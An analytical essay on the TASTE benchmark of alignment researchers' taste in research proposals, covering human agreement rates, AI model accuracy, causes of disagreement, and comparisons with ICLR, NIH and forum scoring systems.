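Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. Discussion seems to have helped only where people were already confident. Agreement there rose from 59% to 68%, but with about 70 comparisons at each stage, that could easily be chance. The one piece of evidence that talking mattered is that agreement stayed at 57% when Baig and colleagues simply averaged each confident researcher's first scores with their partner's.

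Filtering by confidence has better support. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) looked at reviews for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The correlation between reviewers' scores rose from 0.24 at a low confidence level to 0.49 at the highest, which only 10% of reviewers reported. But better papers tended to get less confident reviews, so keeping only the confident judgements may exclude some of the best work.

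Estimated human agreement on the final 92 pairs is 77%. Most of these pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no researcher in the other discussion pairs had scored both. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer, and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties leaves 85 pairs.

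This method adds noise because some people mark more harshly than others. Suppose a harsh marker would give two proposals 2 and 1, and a generous one 4 and 3. Both prefer the first proposal, but if the harsh marker scores only the first and the generous marker only the second, the first gets the lower score, 2 against 3. A stricter method counts only pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, and those may also have been easier to agree on.

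Neither figure is very reliable, because four proposals appear ten times each and three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers. Human agreement falls to about 70% on the 52 pairs that don't include those four proposals.

The best of the 19 AI models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time, which on 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. Some of its errors had little to do with taste. When two proposals answered the same question and the model could see that question, it was right only 31% of the time, apparently because it gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. The researchers could also discuss the proposals, while the models could not. When a reader pointed out this advantage, a member of the team agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

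### Did direction and approach move together?

Baig and colleagues did not report the correlation between the direction and approach scores, though it would be the most useful number here. A low correlation would at least show that researchers can like a plan while doubting its purpose, or the reverse.

A high correlation would be harder to interpret. People who choose good problems may also design good experiments, or a scorer who likes the direction may score the plan leniently, as Mahoney's reviewers rated the same method higher when they liked the result. Scorers were also told that the approach score typically correlates with the score for the research question, which could have raised the correlation.

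Comparing scores across people would help separate these explanations. Suppose Ada and Bruno both score all the proposals, and their approach scores correlate at 0.3, as do their direction scores. If proposals with good directions also tend to have good approaches, Ada's direction scores should correlate with Bruno's approach scores nearly as strongly, at perhaps 0.25. If her direction scores correlate at only 0.05 with his approach scores but at 0.7 with her own, most of the link comes from her general impression of each proposal. The team offers its data to safety researchers on request, so someone could do this calculation without collecting more scores.

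### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
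| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or ignorance of earlier work. People can resolve these by reading more carefully or talking to each other, whatever they believe about superintelligence, so a funder who sees two reviewers disagree shouldn't assume they have different worldviews.

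The first category is the closest to worldview, but it also includes much narrower questions. Researchers can find out in a few weeks whether a method for detecting lies works on a different model, but they can't yet find out whether it will work on a system much more capable than its developers, which depends on continuity. The team recommends having researchers judge only proposals in their own narrow areas. That should help with questions they can test quickly, but people who work in the same area often share premises, so it could raise agreement partly by removing anyone who would object.

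Two people can understand each other and still disagree about how much weight to give each criterion. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a proposal to check directly whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model, because it was a simple and basic first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a proposal that drew on evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Both kept their rankings after explaining their reasons.

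Part of this may come from the scoring system. The formula p × q × v has no weights to choose, so if two researchers using it disagreed, they would see which of the three numbers they disagreed about.

Conference reviewers differ in how they weigh separate criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) estimated how the ICLR community as a whole turns scores for those criteria into an overall rating, and how far each reviewer departed from this. Under a simplified model of the review process, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria the same way.

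### The disputes TASTE leaves out

Few of the disputes between alignment camps could have appeared in TASTE. Every proposal describes a small empirical project, and the human proposals behind them came from three areas of empirical safety work. The instructions for writing new ones ruled out most interpretability and asked for ideas "useful to anthropic". There was no agent foundations proposal for a sceptic to score, and all ten researchers do empirical work.

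The marking instructions narrowed the range of views further. Researchers were told to imagine themselves as mentors in Anthropic's programme and to concentrate on questions where they could form preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". Someone with an unusual view of the field could follow this instruction only by setting that view aside or skipping the question. Researchers who reported strong confidence may have partly meant that they were confident their colleagues would agree.

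The last step kept only confident judgements with a wide gap in scores, which left 50 of the 135 proposals. The 92 remaining pairs include 16 contested ones, where most of the other researchers' comparisons went against the chosen answer. But the 77% comes from people with similar backgrounds judging the proposals they felt surest about, so a funder can infer little from it about how well the same people would judge a proposal from MIRI.

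To address worldview, TASTE would need proposals and researchers from several camps, and it would have to keep the pairs the researchers disagreed on. If empirical and agent foundations researchers gave opposite direction scores but similar approach scores, that would be good evidence that people can separate the two.

### Other systems with separate scores

ICLR has asked for separate scores on a far larger scale. Its reviewers mark each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, which is close to execution quality, and for contribution, which depends more on what the reviewer thinks is important. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, analysed more than 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the average scores:

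| Outcome | Soundness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a talk | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Accepted as a poster | 2.87 | 2.67 |
| Rejected | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| Withdrawn | 2.34 | 2.08 |

Soundness and contribution scores are correlated, and the overall rating follows contribution more closely than soundness. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 human reviews of papers that an automated research system wrote, in which the overall rating also correlated more strongly with contribution (0.74) than with soundness (0.65). Good papers may be good in both ways, so the correlation between the two scores doesn't prove that reviewers confuse them.

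In 2025, after authors replied to their reviews, reviewers raised the overall rating in 10,728 reviews but changed the soundness score in only 1,325 of these. Many reviewers seem to have formed an overall opinion directly and treated the separate scores as a formality.

Reviewers also agree no better about soundness than about contribution. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) attributes about 16% of the variation in soundness scores in 2024 and 17% in 2025 to differences between papers, compared with 19% in both years for contribution. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from noise. These figures don't suggest that execution is easier to judge, though the comparison is slightly biased against soundness, because papers seem to differ less in soundness, which leaves less for reviewers to agree about. Still, a funder can't assume that quick reviews will produce a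 reliable score for execution just because the form includes one.

Medical funders also score the researcher. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks reviewers to give separate scores for a project's significance, approach and investigators, along with two other criteria. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues studied 123,707 applications in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (2016) and found that approach predicted the overall score best, with significance second. At ICLR, the criterion closer to importance was the best predictor, so people who have the same two kinds of score can still combine them very differently.

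NIH reviewers seem to distinguish between criteria. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* looked at grants for early-career scientists, where reviewers score the candidate and the research plan separately. All the criteria were positively correlated, but the highest correlation between any two was 0.63, for mentor and environment, so candidate and research plan shared at most about 40% of their variation. Of these results, this is the most encouraging for judging a person apart from a project, though most candidates got good scores, and a narrow range tends to lower correlations.

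A researcher's reputation may still affect the other scores. On the NIH's scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst, reviewers gave experienced investigators an average of 2.0 as investigators and 2.9 for the significance of their projects. Investigators who were new to major NIH grants, but no longer early in their careers, averaged 2.9 and 3.5. The difference in significance scores may arise because experienced investigators choose better problems or because reviewers assume that they do.

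LessWrong uses a simpler version of the same idea. Readers cast one vote on whether a comment is a good contribution and another on whether they agree with it. The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the same system, and in an early tally of its comments the two totals were strongly related, with only a few outliers. This may be because people upvote what they already believe, but true comments should also tend to attract both kinds of vote, and a comment that more people read can collect more of each. The outliers at least show that some readers will upvote a comment they think is wrong.

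### Expert agreement as the correct answer

On both forums, established members' votes can count for more than newcomers'. Ruby, who works on LessWrong, argued in 2024 that alignment research as a whole relies on something similar. Ruby said people can know that research is good either by seeing that it works, as when someone builds a machine and it flies, or by hearing that it is good from people whose judgement others trust. Ruby considered the first way better, but thought only the second was available for the outcome that matters, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Even when an experiment on current models succeeds, Ruby argued, people can only predict that it will be useful.

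Ruby compared this to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by counting the links to them and giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Similarly, researchers gain influence when influential researchers approve of their work, and their own approval then counts for more.

This can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose one camp starts with 60% of the influence in a field and gives 90% of its approval to its own work and 10% to the other camp's. The second camp starts with 40% and gives 70% of its approval to its own work and 30% to the first camp's. After one round, the first camp has 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66% of the influence. If nothing else changes, its share settles at 75%, and it would settle there even if the second camp had started with nearly all the influence. The second camp ends up with less influence because it is more willing to see merit in work it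 disagrees with, and the calculation doesn't include the quality of the research.

Real researchers also listen to arguments. One commenter pointed out that people who multiply 67 by 23 in their heads can settle any disagreement by going through the working, without deferring to anyone. The commenter thought alignment researchers should reach agreement the same way, and that a field that mostly defers has gone wrong. Ruby accepted the example but doubted that it extended to anything as hard as alignment.

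Some flaws in research can probably be demonstrated in much the same way as a multiplication error. For example, a researcher can show a colleague that an experiment has no control group. Someone could also spend four months carrying out a TASTE proposal to find out whether its approach produces a clear answer. That would test the approach directly, but any score for the direction would still depend largely on a prediction.

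TASTE's answers are all trusted opinions, on both direction and approach. *IdeaTaste* (2026) relies on the opinion of a whole field, scoring AI models by how closely their proposals match the papers that the same research communities later published. By that standard, models were fairly good at finding the directions a community pursued but rarely found its concrete approaches. However, a community can neglect a good direction for years, and a model that proposed it would get no credit. Blinded experts gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests most of those ideas were weak, but the experts may share the community's assumptions.

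Researchers can agree often and still share a mistake. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better of two proposals 87% of the time. Two of them will then agree on about 77% of pairs, as in TASTE, and a perfect judge would match each researcher's answers 87% of the time. If they all also hold a false premise that makes the worse proposal look better on a fifth of the pairs, they will still agree 77% of the time. But the perfect judge will match their answers only about 72% of the time, and so will appear to have worse taste than the researchers.
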